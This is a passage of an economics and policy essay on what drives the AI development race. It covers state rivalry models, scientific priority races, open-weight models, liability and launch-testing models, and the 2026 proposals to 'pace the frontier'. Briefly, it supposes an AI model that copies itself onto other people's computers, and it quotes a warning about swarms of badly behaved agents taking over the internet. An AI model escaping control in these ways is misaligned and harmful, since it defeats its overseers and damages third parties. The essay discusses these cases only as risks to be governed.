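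The model supports the view that removing the profit motive would not remove the effort, but it gives less support to the idea that teams would still race. The determined team invests 0.75 even without a rival, so it is fast without racing in the strict sense. It invests one unit less for each unit a rival invests, because the rival's investment lowers its chances and hence its budget. Heavy investment also need not mean carelessness. Naudé and Dimitri partly welcome it, arguing that it improves the quality of the research.

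A team that cares about winning rather than profit still has to break even. It can spend only what it expects to earn, so a tax on the prize would cut its budget. The only exception is a team whose backers, such as a government, are willing to lose money.

### Rivalry between states

The US government openly treats AI as a contest. A presidential order of January 2025 made it policy to sustain and enhance America's global dominance in AI, and the White House titled its strategy that July *Winning the Race*. By March 2026 President Trump had accepted some regulation, including protections for children. But the goal was still American “dominance”, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, and his plan was to speed up data-centre construction and override state AI laws.

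China's official language is milder. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. A government plan the following month focused on spreading AI through industry and public services. This may reflect different priorities, although a country that is behind also has reason to call for sharing technology.

Companies do most of the frontier work in both the United States and China, so national rivalry affects the race partly by discouraging governments from regulating them. In Gan's calculations, a rule that bound every laboratory slowed them far more than anything else. An American law would bind only American laboratories, and a government that fears China will hesitate to pass it.

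In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) tries to explain why states would race even if they expected racing to leave them worse off. Under standard investment theory, investors should wait when a project is very uncertain, because waiting brings information and avoids expensive mistakes. Tan argues that this reasoning fails for AGI because a state that waits would still suffer from its rival's mistakes.

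In the model, whichever of two states deploys AGI first receives

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other receives

SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it works safely, and D is the damage to both states if it doesn't. I is the investment, and S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. Tan assumes that S is close to zero because the winner would dominate everything. The damage term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a state's choice, however large D is. The state goes first whenever its extra share of the value exceeds I.

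In an invented example, V is 10, I is 1, D is 100 and S is zero, with an 80 percent chance that AGI is safe. Going first is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and coming second is worth −20, so each state would rather go first, although both expect to lose by it. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the “suicide region”. Here it runs from V = 1.25, above which going first is better than coming second, to V = 26.25, above which deployment is worthwhile in its own right.

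Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, a country that held its fire could expect to survive, so a more destructive war gave both sides a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI model, holding back offers no such protection. Dziuda gives a similar explanation for why companies take part in a race they expect to end badly.

The model becomes more relevant to taxes when each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state still gives itself an 80 percent chance of building safe AGI but gives its rival only 70. Its loss from coming second rises from 20 to 30, and its advantage from going first rises from 7 to 17. The additional 10 comes entirely from its fear of the rival's carelessness. Tan calls this addition the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning among company leaders. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's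 safety standards, and Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

The next table adds a tax that takes the whole value of AGI from the winner:

| | Rival thought equally safe | Rival thought less safe |
|---|---|---|
| Go first and keep the prize | −13 | −13 |
| Go first and lose the prize to tax | −21 | −21 |
| Rival goes first | −20 | −30 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

When the two sides trust each other equally, the tax works because going first is now worth slightly less than coming second, so neither side hurries. When one side distrusts the other, it still prefers to go first, by 9, even though it would earn nothing. This is the strongest form of the argument that a profit tax would target the wrong motive. Even slight distrust could have this effect. With D at 100, a gap of two percentage points between the two chances of safety would be enough.

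The premium grows with D, so in Tan's model the people most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. A small disaster that frightened everyone could speed up the race.

### Why racing may not serve even a state's interests

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the idea that powerful states should race out of self-interest. They doubt that the winner would dominate, and they argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and makes technical safety research less likely to work. They think cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

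Their point about risk challenges the central step in Tan's argument, because the damage cancels out only if AGI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it first. But a rival that no longer feels hurried might take more time over safety. If that raised its chance of success from 80 to 90 percent in the example, a state that came second would lose 10 points instead of 20, and would do better by letting its rival go first than by going first and losing 13. Whether racing is rational therefore depends on how a rival would respond if a state slowed down. Tan's baseline model leaves out that response, although it assumes elsewhere that safety improves with time.

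The doubt about domination changes the result less. With the same numbers and equal trust, the runner-up would have to keep about 44 percent of AGI's value before going first stopped being attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would therefore need to show that coming second was nearly as good as winning, not just that the loser would survive.

Cooperation is the more promising reply, because the best row in the table is the one in which nobody deploys. A state confident that its rival would wait would get 0 by waiting and −13 by deploying, so it would have no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side hurries even if it is sure the other will go slowly. In the suicide region, a truce could sustain itself once each side could check on the other, and the side most afraid of its rival would gain most from it. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would help while both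 sides are far from AGI. Close to AGI, monitoring could backfire, because a state that saw its rival about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

It is also unclear how much states are racing each other. Tan's evidence includes American export controls on chips and China's investment in computing centres, but also a projected $100 billion supercomputer, a joint venture of Microsoft and OpenAI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought government investment was modest. If companies are doing most of the spending, what is described as a race between states may partly be a race between companies.

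### Telling a mission from a business

Most of what a frontier developer does, like Anthropic's leases and sales, would serve a mission and a business equally well. New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* reports that OpenAI and its leaders described the company in that case as a "mission-driven market leader", claiming both motives. Cowen believes the leaders when they say they are altruistic, but he also says they have obvious selfish motives for doing the same things.

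A mission alone doesn't require a race. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI's goal was for AGI to go well for humanity, not for OpenAI to be the one that built it. Someone who meant that would be glad to see a trustworthy competitor finish first. The mission leads to a race only if leaders also believe that their competitors are untrustworthy, and that belief is very convenient for anyone who will be rich and powerful if they win. The belief may be sincere and still depend on the money, in which case a tax that made winning less lucrative might lead some leaders to trust their rivals a little more.

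SpaceX's contract to sell computing power to Anthropic suggests that fear of rivals has limits. Musk would probably not have agreed to it if he thought it would be dangerous for Anthropic to win.

Cost is the bigger problem for the view that fear and mission alone would keep the race going. In all its years as a non-profit, OpenAI raised roughly $135 million. One year's rent on the equipment lease Anthropic disclosed in 2026 is about 185 times that. Donations on that scale could not cover such bills, and most investors would not pay them just to keep AGI out of Altman's hands.

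The United States or China could fund a frontier laboratory out of general taxation for years without earning anything from it, and a tax on AI profits would not change that government's reasons for doing so. Fear of rivals would most easily survive a profit tax in a government-funded race, but companies still fund most of the current race.

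## The case that scientific credit would keep researchers racing

The 2023 tax proposal includes a guess that the wish to publish would push researchers much less hard than profit pushes companies. But scientists do race when little money is at stake. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) mentions Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who fought over which of them had invented calculus, and Charles Darwin, who was distraught to receive a manuscript from Alfred Wallace that closely resembled his own unpublished theory. These men wanted priority, or recognition as the first to make a discovery.

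The sociologist Robert Merton explained in 1957 why scientists care so much about being first. Once they publish a finding, anyone can use it, so all they own is the credit for finding it. In 1994 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that rewarding scientists with credit for being first makes economic sense. A funder can't easily see how hard a scientist is working but can see who published first, and a second discovery of the same fact adds little to what people know. The reward also gives scientists a reason to share their results.

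The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the rule in 2003, arguing that it spreads scientists sensibly across different approaches. Suppose ten teams are already trying the most promising approach to a problem. An eleventh would add little to the chance of success and would probably not come first, so it has a reason to try something else, which is also better for society. This is a good defence of how scientists choose their projects, but it doesn't address how carefully they work afterwards.

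Researchers' jobs, funding and standing depend on papers, so they try to publish early and often, even on questions that nobody else is studying. They race only when they fear that someone else will reach a result first.

### How a rival shortens the work

Hill and Stein model two scientists who have the same idea and cannot see each other's progress. Each decides how many months, m, to work before publishing, and can expect this much credit:

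credit = e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [wF + (1 − w)S]

P is the project's potential, or the value of a perfect answer. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time but by less each month. F is the fraction of the project's value that the first team receives as credit, S is the smaller fraction for the second team, and w is the chance of being first. As in Gan's model, r discounts later rewards.

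Another month of work raises Q but lowers w. Suppose the rival is certainly working on the project and is equally likely to have started at any time from six months earlier to six months later. If both plan to work for the same length of time, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and working one more month lowers a scientist's chance by 8.3 percentage points. If the second team gets no credit, that delay reduces the scientist's expected credit by a sixth. The work must improve by at least 20 percent to make up for the loss, so the scientist publishes sooner than someone working alone would.

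P multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best time to publish as long as the chance of having a rival stays the same. But important projects attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein's model predicts that scientists will hurry most on the most important work.

### Racing to solve proteins

Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The scientists grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Spending more time can produce better crystals and a better fit. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores every structure on how well it matches the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality.

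Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting how often others would cite it, using facts that scientists would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential structures were in a race with another team, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality also dropped among structures from the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't fully explain the difference.

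The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for size reduced the gap by only about 10 percent, but size may not account for everything that makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with solving as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to fear a rival.

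Structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. Both groups produced lower-quality structures for more promising proteins, but quality fell more steeply among the other scientists. Hill and Stein estimate from these differences that competition shortened work on high-potential structures by more than four months, or about 20 percent, and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The estimates assume that any hidden difficulty affected both groups equally. They probably understate the effect of competition, because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about priority.

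The groups that cared least about publishing took about seven months on average between collecting their data and depositing a structure. The other groups took about 20 months, partly because most of them were also writing a paper. Judging by speed alone would therefore misidentify which groups were racing.

A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields believed they faced, and those who expected more worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

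These studies show that researchers can race without a large commercial prize, though some of the scientists in the data worked in industry. They also suggest that competing for credit may speed up work only moderately. A 20 percent cut in working time is much smaller than the cut in Gan's calculation, where a commercial contest shortens the period from 55 months to 18. The comparison is loose, because Hill and Stein measured only how much more scientists rushed promising projects, and Gan assumed the racing speed.

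Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, based on about $120,000 per structure. Researchers can improve a poor protein structure later, but an AI developer that skips a safety test may not get a second attempt.

### What coming second costs

How much scientists should hurry depends on how much credit they would lose by finishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which at least two teams had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. The archive usually hides a deposit until publication, two to six months later. The losing teams had therefore finished their work and would have been first without a rival.

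The second team's paper was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21 percent fewer citations, but it still collected 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Among papers in the same journal, the difference in citations was only 4 percent, so most of the citation penalty came from editors' preference for new results. Some journals now give scientists a grace period after a rival publishes, which directly reduces the reward for speed.

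Losing also reduced citations to scientists' future work, by 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans. Reputation affected how the winning and losing laboratories split citations. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65 percent of them, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent.

Scientists thought losing was both likelier and more costly than it was. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them and compared their answers with the archive:

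| | Scientists' estimate | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after submission | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

These beliefs make a large difference in the earlier example. If coming second means losing 59 percent of the credit, another month is worth taking only if it improves the work by about 7.5 percent. At the true loss of 21 percent, a 2 percent improvement would be enough. Better information might therefore slow scientists down even if the rewards stayed the same, whereas a profit tax would change neither the rewards nor the beliefs.

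### Too many papers

Researchers in machine learning and theoretical computer science publish much of their work at annual conferences. The number of papers they send has exploded, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from the organisers of a leading theory conference:

| Papers submitted | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | 2027 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 12,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
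| STOC (theory) | about 800 | about 800 | 1,665 |

The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027. The last figure in the table comes from STOC's public list of submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML, another large machine-learning conference, involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026.

Publication pressure explains only part of the rise in the number of papers. The organisers of ICLR say the field was already growing quickly before AI tools could do much of the work, and that these tools now let people produce what look like papers without understanding them. They also say competition for jobs pushes both newcomers and established researchers to use the tools to publish more. If a paper takes a tenth of the effort it used to, the number of papers could rise steeply even if researchers feel no more pressure than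 before.

Conferences have responded by limiting submissions. ICLR now allows each author 20 papers, and only one of those can lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. The 20-paper limit is loose, since fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded it the year before. STOC allows five papers per author, requires authors to post each one publicly before the deadline, and asks for a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work. STOC's organisers hope that posting papers publicly will discourage unfinished drafts and that the videos will expose authors who don't understand their own results.

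These rules address the large number of papers being submitted, but someone who submits 20 papers may not be trying to publish any of them before a rival does. The counts are good evidence that researchers want publications and can now produce them with little effort, but weak evidence that fear of rivals is speeding up AI research.

Some papers show more direct signs of haste. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR submissions and 10 other papers with results that their own text describes as made up, or with blanks where results should be. One contains predicted values that “must be replaced by measured results before submission”. Shah cautions that such statements do not prove intent to deceive or that AI wrote the papers. Because these 30 papers were found by searching for the problem, they can't show how common it is. The researchers may also have been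 hurrying to meet a deadline rather than to beat a rival.

An editor at the journal TMLR invited the researchers behind ten submissions that were heading for rejection to discuss their work. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about it. These were among the weakest submissions, so they are weak evidence about researchers whose ideas are likely to reach a frontier model.

Machine learning researchers routinely post preprints, which are papers shared online before peer review, while 80 percent of structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey said they rarely or never circulated findings this way. Posting a preprint lets a team claim priority as soon as it finishes, so a rival can't overtake it during months of review. It also lets that rival learn from the work and build on it almost at once.

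Leaderboards, which rank models publicly by their test scores, offer another kind of credit. Unlike credit for a discovery, which is permanent, first place lasts only until somebody gets a higher score, so a team has to keep improving to hold it. The reward for a university group is mostly prestige, but a company can also use its ranking as advertising, and a tax on profits would make the ranking less valuable to the company.

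### A race in ideas, a race in scale

Frontier AI companies often give up scientific credit to protect their lead. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition as well as safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategically important. If these companies mainly wanted credit, they would have published more and sooner.

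Dasgupta and David help explain the change by distinguishing academic science, where people disclose findings to earn credit, from commercial technology, where people keep findings secret to earn money. A researcher can move from one to the other by changing jobs. Many people at frontier developers trained in universities and probably still want their peers' admiration, but their employers decide what they may publish. They may still get some of that admiration when their company launches a model clearly better than everyone else's, even if outsiders never learn how it works.

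Scientific credit also can't pay for large models. Anthropic's equipment lease alone costs about $25 billion a year. A good scientific reputation helps a company hire and raise money, but investors who expected no profit would put in much less. Without the prospect of profit, researchers who wanted credit would still want to build the most capable model, but most of them could not afford to.

Researchers could afford to keep looking for better methods, because theoretical work needs little computing power and they can try many ideas on small models. A race for scientific credit would still affect the frontier, because companies can use published ideas without publishing anything themselves. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year.

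If a tax halved what a developer could spend on computing power, but published research every year doubled what each unit of computing power could achieve, the developer would be only about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. In practice the delay would probably be longer, because some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and academics without enough chips couldn't tell which. So publication pressure could sustain a race in ideas, but the largest models would improve more slowly than they do with today's combination of ideas and money.

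### Why give a model away?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that releasing open-weight models was more a cultural act than a commercial one and would earn the company respect. He said DeepSeek lost little by releasing them, and that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work. He also argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage and that its lasting strength is its team.

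This is good evidence that prestige influences what at least one leading laboratory releases, but weaker evidence that prestige makes the laboratory hurry. Even a company that cared only about profit would want respect, because it helps to recruit engineers. Liang also said that DeepSeek's problem was access to advanced chips, not money, so its backers had already solved the funding problem that would stop most people who race for credit.

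Companies also have business reasons for openness. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* treats openness as one way firms compete. A company chooses how much of its model, training data, code and documentation to share, and what it shares helps other developers build products on its model cheaply. A company that sells something else, such as cloud computing, may gain from giving its model away.

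*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* argues that open models may also make racing less profitable for other developers, because customers will pay only for a model's improvement over the free alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's most profitable option is to spend $4 billion on a model that earns $8 billion. If someone then releases a free model that would be worth $4 billion to the same customers, the company's revenue falls to $4 billion and its profit disappears.

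But the company may not slow down. Each extra dollar of training still improves its model as much as before, so $4 billion is still the best amount to spend if it stays in the market. In this example, a free model can push companies out of the race without slowing those that stay. If customers instead want something better than the free model but don't care how much better, a company would aim to be just slightly ahead.

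### Publishing first, or publishing everything

Researchers hurry because they want to publish first. But if everyone published everything, companies might slow down, since none could keep a lead.

Gan works out the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. They all then work from a single frontier. A laboratory that does more research brings forward its rivals' finishing dates as much as its own, so extra speed no longer improves its chance of the prize. Each laboratory also counts the full danger of its research. It gets only a third of the influence over when everyone finishes, but its research adds only a third of the danger, so the two stay in proportion. Its hurdle for another month of delay falls to

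V = r

This equals the hurdle of 0.25 percent a month under a common rule, so capability research falls from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent, as it does under that rule.

However, Gan's laboratories get nothing from scientific credit, and publishing is how scientists earn it. Suppose the three laboratories also divided some credit in proportion to how much research each one published. They would again have something to take from each other, and the hurdle in Gan's model would become

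V = r + (N − 1)c/m

Here c is the credit that each laboratory expects, as a share of everything it has at stake, and m is how strongly research affects timing. If the industry does 1 percent more research, it finishes m/100 months sooner. With Gan's figures, m is about 8.3 at the slow pace and 5.6 at the racing pace.

If credit made up only 2 percent of each laboratory's stake, the hurdle would rise to about 0.75 percent a month and research to about 0.33 percent of computing power. That would cancel part of the benefit of openness but leave the laboratories far slower than today's assumed pace. Credit would have to make up about 22 percent of the stake to bring research back to 50 percent of computing power. That share seems far too high for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but credit may be most of what a university group can win. Openness could therefore slow companies while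 leaving academics racing.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. Laboratories often publish late, which gives them a head start. With Gan's value for κ, a six-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by almost 1.6. Laboratories also keep some research private, which gives them a private reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

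Computing power is a further obstacle. If two companies read the same paper at the same time, the one with more chips will usually be first to turn it into a better model. Publishing the finished model as well would narrow that gap, but it would also give the model to foreign developers, including any that did not intend to slow down.

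## The case that profit can restrain the race

The profit motive can slow a race because a company that wants profit also has profits to lose. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, the team that wanted profit stopped investing earlier than the team that only wanted to win. Profit also restrains laboratories in Gan's model, because a catastrophe would destroy each laboratory's existing business as well as the prize. If those businesses were worth twice as much and the prize stayed the same size, the laboratories would still race, but more slowly. Each would delay another month to reduce the danger by 5.75 percent, whereas it would otherwise require a reduction of 8.25 percent.

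### Customers who pay for safety

A developer can also profit directly from safety by charging more for a model that makes fewer costly mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Suppose these businesses are travel agencies, and their chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies would bear the fines and damage to their reputation, and the supplier would bear none of these losses. But a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the supplier can charge them a higher fee.

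In the model, each agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety training the supplier does, and k is the amount the agency adds using its own data. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive mistakes are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the supplier's general training is less useful to a travel agency than training on its own bookings.

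The supplier chooses n first and then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then add their own training and compete for customers. As long as they are still adding some, the supplier's work is valuable because it saves them money. If they pay by subscription, the supplier stops at

n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

m is the number of agencies, and φ is the supplier's bargaining power, which sets its share of the savings. λ and λₚ are what a unit of training costs an agency and the supplier. With 20 agencies, equal training costs, and ρ and φ both at one half, n is 25. The industry as a whole would earn most if n were 100. The supplier stops early because it pays for all of its training but receives only half the benefit.

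The chatbots may be equally safe even if the supplier spends less, since the agencies make up the difference at greater expense. The supplier's lower spending can reduce safety only when the agencies have stopped adding their own training. The supplier also invests less if customers pay by usage, as most of Anthropic's do, because usage fees discourage sales and leave the supplier a smaller share of the gains.

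Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Competition can also discourage safety spending by leaving the agencies with less profit to protect. Tsoy argues that having several suppliers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided customers find it somewhat difficult to switch. An agency that used a free open-weight model would have to do all the extra safety training itself, and would generally end up with a less safe chatbot.

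This is a good reason to expect developers to fix mistakes that their customers notice, but a much weaker reason to expect them to slow down. The model has no launch date, so a supplier can't gain by releasing early. In the model, extra safety training also never makes the product less useful, and access to AI never allows one business to drive the others out of the market. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main reason people worry about the race.

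### Letting a rival go first

A company may want to delay a launch so that a competitor discovers the problems first and bears the losses. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that this incentive can make companies wait too long, but that under other conditions they launch too soon.

In their model, two companies each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each can launch immediately or spend the first period testing. Launching shows for certain whether the product is safe, and a company can withdraw an unsafe product before the second period. Testing does not harm the public but may miss a flaw. If only one company launches in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other company enters.

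Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole market is worth $100 million in profit per period, each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product costs its maker $450 million in liability. Suppose also that tests are perfectly accurate. Launching without testing would bring $80 million in expected profit and $90 million in expected liability, a net loss of $10 million, so two companies acting together would test first.

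Acting separately, each also considers its share of the later market. If the two products have some flaws in common, both might turn out to be safe 72 percent of the time. The company that launched first then has the larger share. How much larger determines what happens:

| Share kept by the first to launch | Benefit of launching now if the rival tests | Benefit of launching now if the rival launches | Result |
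|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −$6.4 million | −$1.4 million | Both test |
| 60% | −$2.8 million | +$2.2 million | Each copies what it expects the other to do |
| 70% | +$4.4 million | +$9.4 million | Both launch untested |

Launching looks better when the rival also launches because the companies share the market, and with it the expected loss. In the middle row, fear of missing out is enough to start a race neither company wants. When both launch untested, each is $5 million worse off than if both had tested.

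Making the products more alike makes this worse. If they shared all their flaws, both would be safe 80 percent of the time instead of 72 percent. The companies would then be more likely to compete in the later market, and a head start would be worth more.

Now suppose instead that tests miss a quarter of unsafe products, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 25 percent. The first to launch keeps only 55 percent of the market. The companies' expected profits, in millions of dollars, are:

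| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 12.9, B gets 12.9 | A gets 33.8, B gets 3.8 |
| **A launches** | A gets 3.8, B gets 33.8 | A gets 18.8, B gets 18.8 |

Company A earns more by waiting, whether or not company B launches its product. If B launches, A learns whether its own product is safe without having to launch it, and loses little of the market. B reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both wait too long, although both would earn more if both launched.

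"Too slowly" here means too slowly for the companies. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the companies earn, and an unsafe product costs society more than about $1.07 billion, the delay benefits everyone else.

More generally, Choi and colleagues find that companies are likely to launch too early when being first brings a large advantage and the risk is not too high. As the risk rises, they become more likely to wait too long than to launch too early. When the risk is high enough, no company would launch in the first period even if they coordinated. Better tests have no simple effect, because they make waiting more attractive both to each company separately and to the companies jointly.

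Frontier developers seem closer to the conditions that favor launching early than to those that favor waiting. Choi and colleagues point out that a leader collects data from its users, can use its best model to help build the next one, and may keep customers who have built their work around its product. The leading models are also built in similar ways. But nobody has measured how much of the market an early launch secures, and in the example developers wait if that share is 55 percent and race if it is 70 percent.

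Even where the model predicts delay, companies delay only the release, so a developer could hold back a finished product while training its successor as fast as possible. The assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe product also fails in the worst cases, such as an AI model that has copied itself to other people's computers.

### Harm to strangers

If a chatbot helps a criminal rob someone who has never used AI, neither the developer nor its customer loses money unless a court or regulator makes them pay or the story damages their reputation. Profit can therefore make a developer careful about such harm only to the extent that others hold it responsible.

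Choi and colleagues work out how much an unsafe product should cost a company that has no competitors:

L = D/(1 + C)

L is the company's liability, D is the total damage, and C is what customers gain from a safe product, as a multiple of the company's profit. If that gain equals the company's profit, the company should pay half of the damage. Making it pay for all of the damage would make it too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only half of the benefit.

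This rule isn't enough when there are two companies. In the first example, if an unsafe product does $900 million of damage and customers gain as much as the companies earn, the correct liability is $450 million. But if the first to launch gets a 70 percent share, both companies still launch untested, because the rule makes their joint interest match society's while each still wants to get ahead of the other. Liability above $544 million would make both test first, though penalties that high could also hold back products whose benefits justified the risk. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for example by supporting open-weight models, and regulating risky launches directly where that doesn't work.

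Whether the law holds the developer or its customers responsible may matter less than people expect. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves existing liability from the travel agencies to their supplier, the supplier raises its fees to match and nobody's safety spending changes. New liability does increase safety spending when training can prevent most of the accidents. When it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business smaller, which leaves less reason to invest in it.

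Courts also can't collect more from a company than it is worth. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company valued at $1.5 trillion could in principle pay for that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a strong reason to prevent the disaster. A start-up worth $5 billion would go bankrupt after paying for a small part of the damage, so it has no financial reason to care about the rest. Large profits therefore make a developer easier to deter, except from a disaster that would kill most people, because no court would be left to collect damages.

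### A slowdown that would pay

Developers could also earn more if they all trained new models less often. 정 (2026), in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, a Korean report on a Wall Street Journal analysis, explains that less competition would let them cut enormous training costs while still selling their existing models. The saving might be smaller than it looks for a company like Anthropic, which has promised to pay for computing power even if it goes unused, although the company could use the spare capacity to serve customers.

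AI companies might all save money by slowing down together, but that gives none of them a reason to slow down alone. Suppose two developers each have $30 billion of annual sales and spend $10 billion a year on training, leaving $20 billion each. If both stopped training, they would each keep $30 billion. But if only one stopped and lost half its customers to the other, it would be left with $15 billion, while its rival would make $35 billion after training costs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers would earn more under a truce than they do now, but each could earn still more by breaking it while the other kept to it.

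On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to “deliberately pace” automated AI development. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading developers already seemed to be holding back, although they had no formal agreement to do so.

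In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he also wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some of the other largest AI companies soon supported a slowdown.

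The US government instead chose a voluntary accord, which President Trump signed at the White House on September 29 with Amodei, Musk, Brockman and the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

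Those promises might increase spending on safety, but they set no limit on speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company that feared losing customers if it slowed down still had that reason to hurry after signing.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for binding legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside laboratories with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

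### Who gains from going slower?

Several commentators suspected that the companies wanted to save money. In a Semafor column, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Thompson (2026) allowed that the calls for a slower pace might be sincere but argued that slowing down would also help the leading laboratories strategically.

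*AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Customers switch so easily that many left OpenAI for Anthropic almost overnight after one update to Claude. Doctorow compares developers to railway companies that finish a line only to find a rival opening a faster one beside it. A pact to stop competing would save them, but antitrust law forbids dominant companies to make one. In Doctorow's view, fear of superintelligence might persuade the government to allow a pact and to protect the companies from Chinese competitors.

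Doctorow also claims that the companies lose money on every new customer, but Anthropic's accounts suggest otherwise, since its sales now more than cover its computing costs. The argument about switching doesn't depend on that claim. If the switching argument is right, it also weakens the case that customers pay for safety, because Tsoy finds that suppliers whose customers can switch freely compete until they earn nothing and leave the market.

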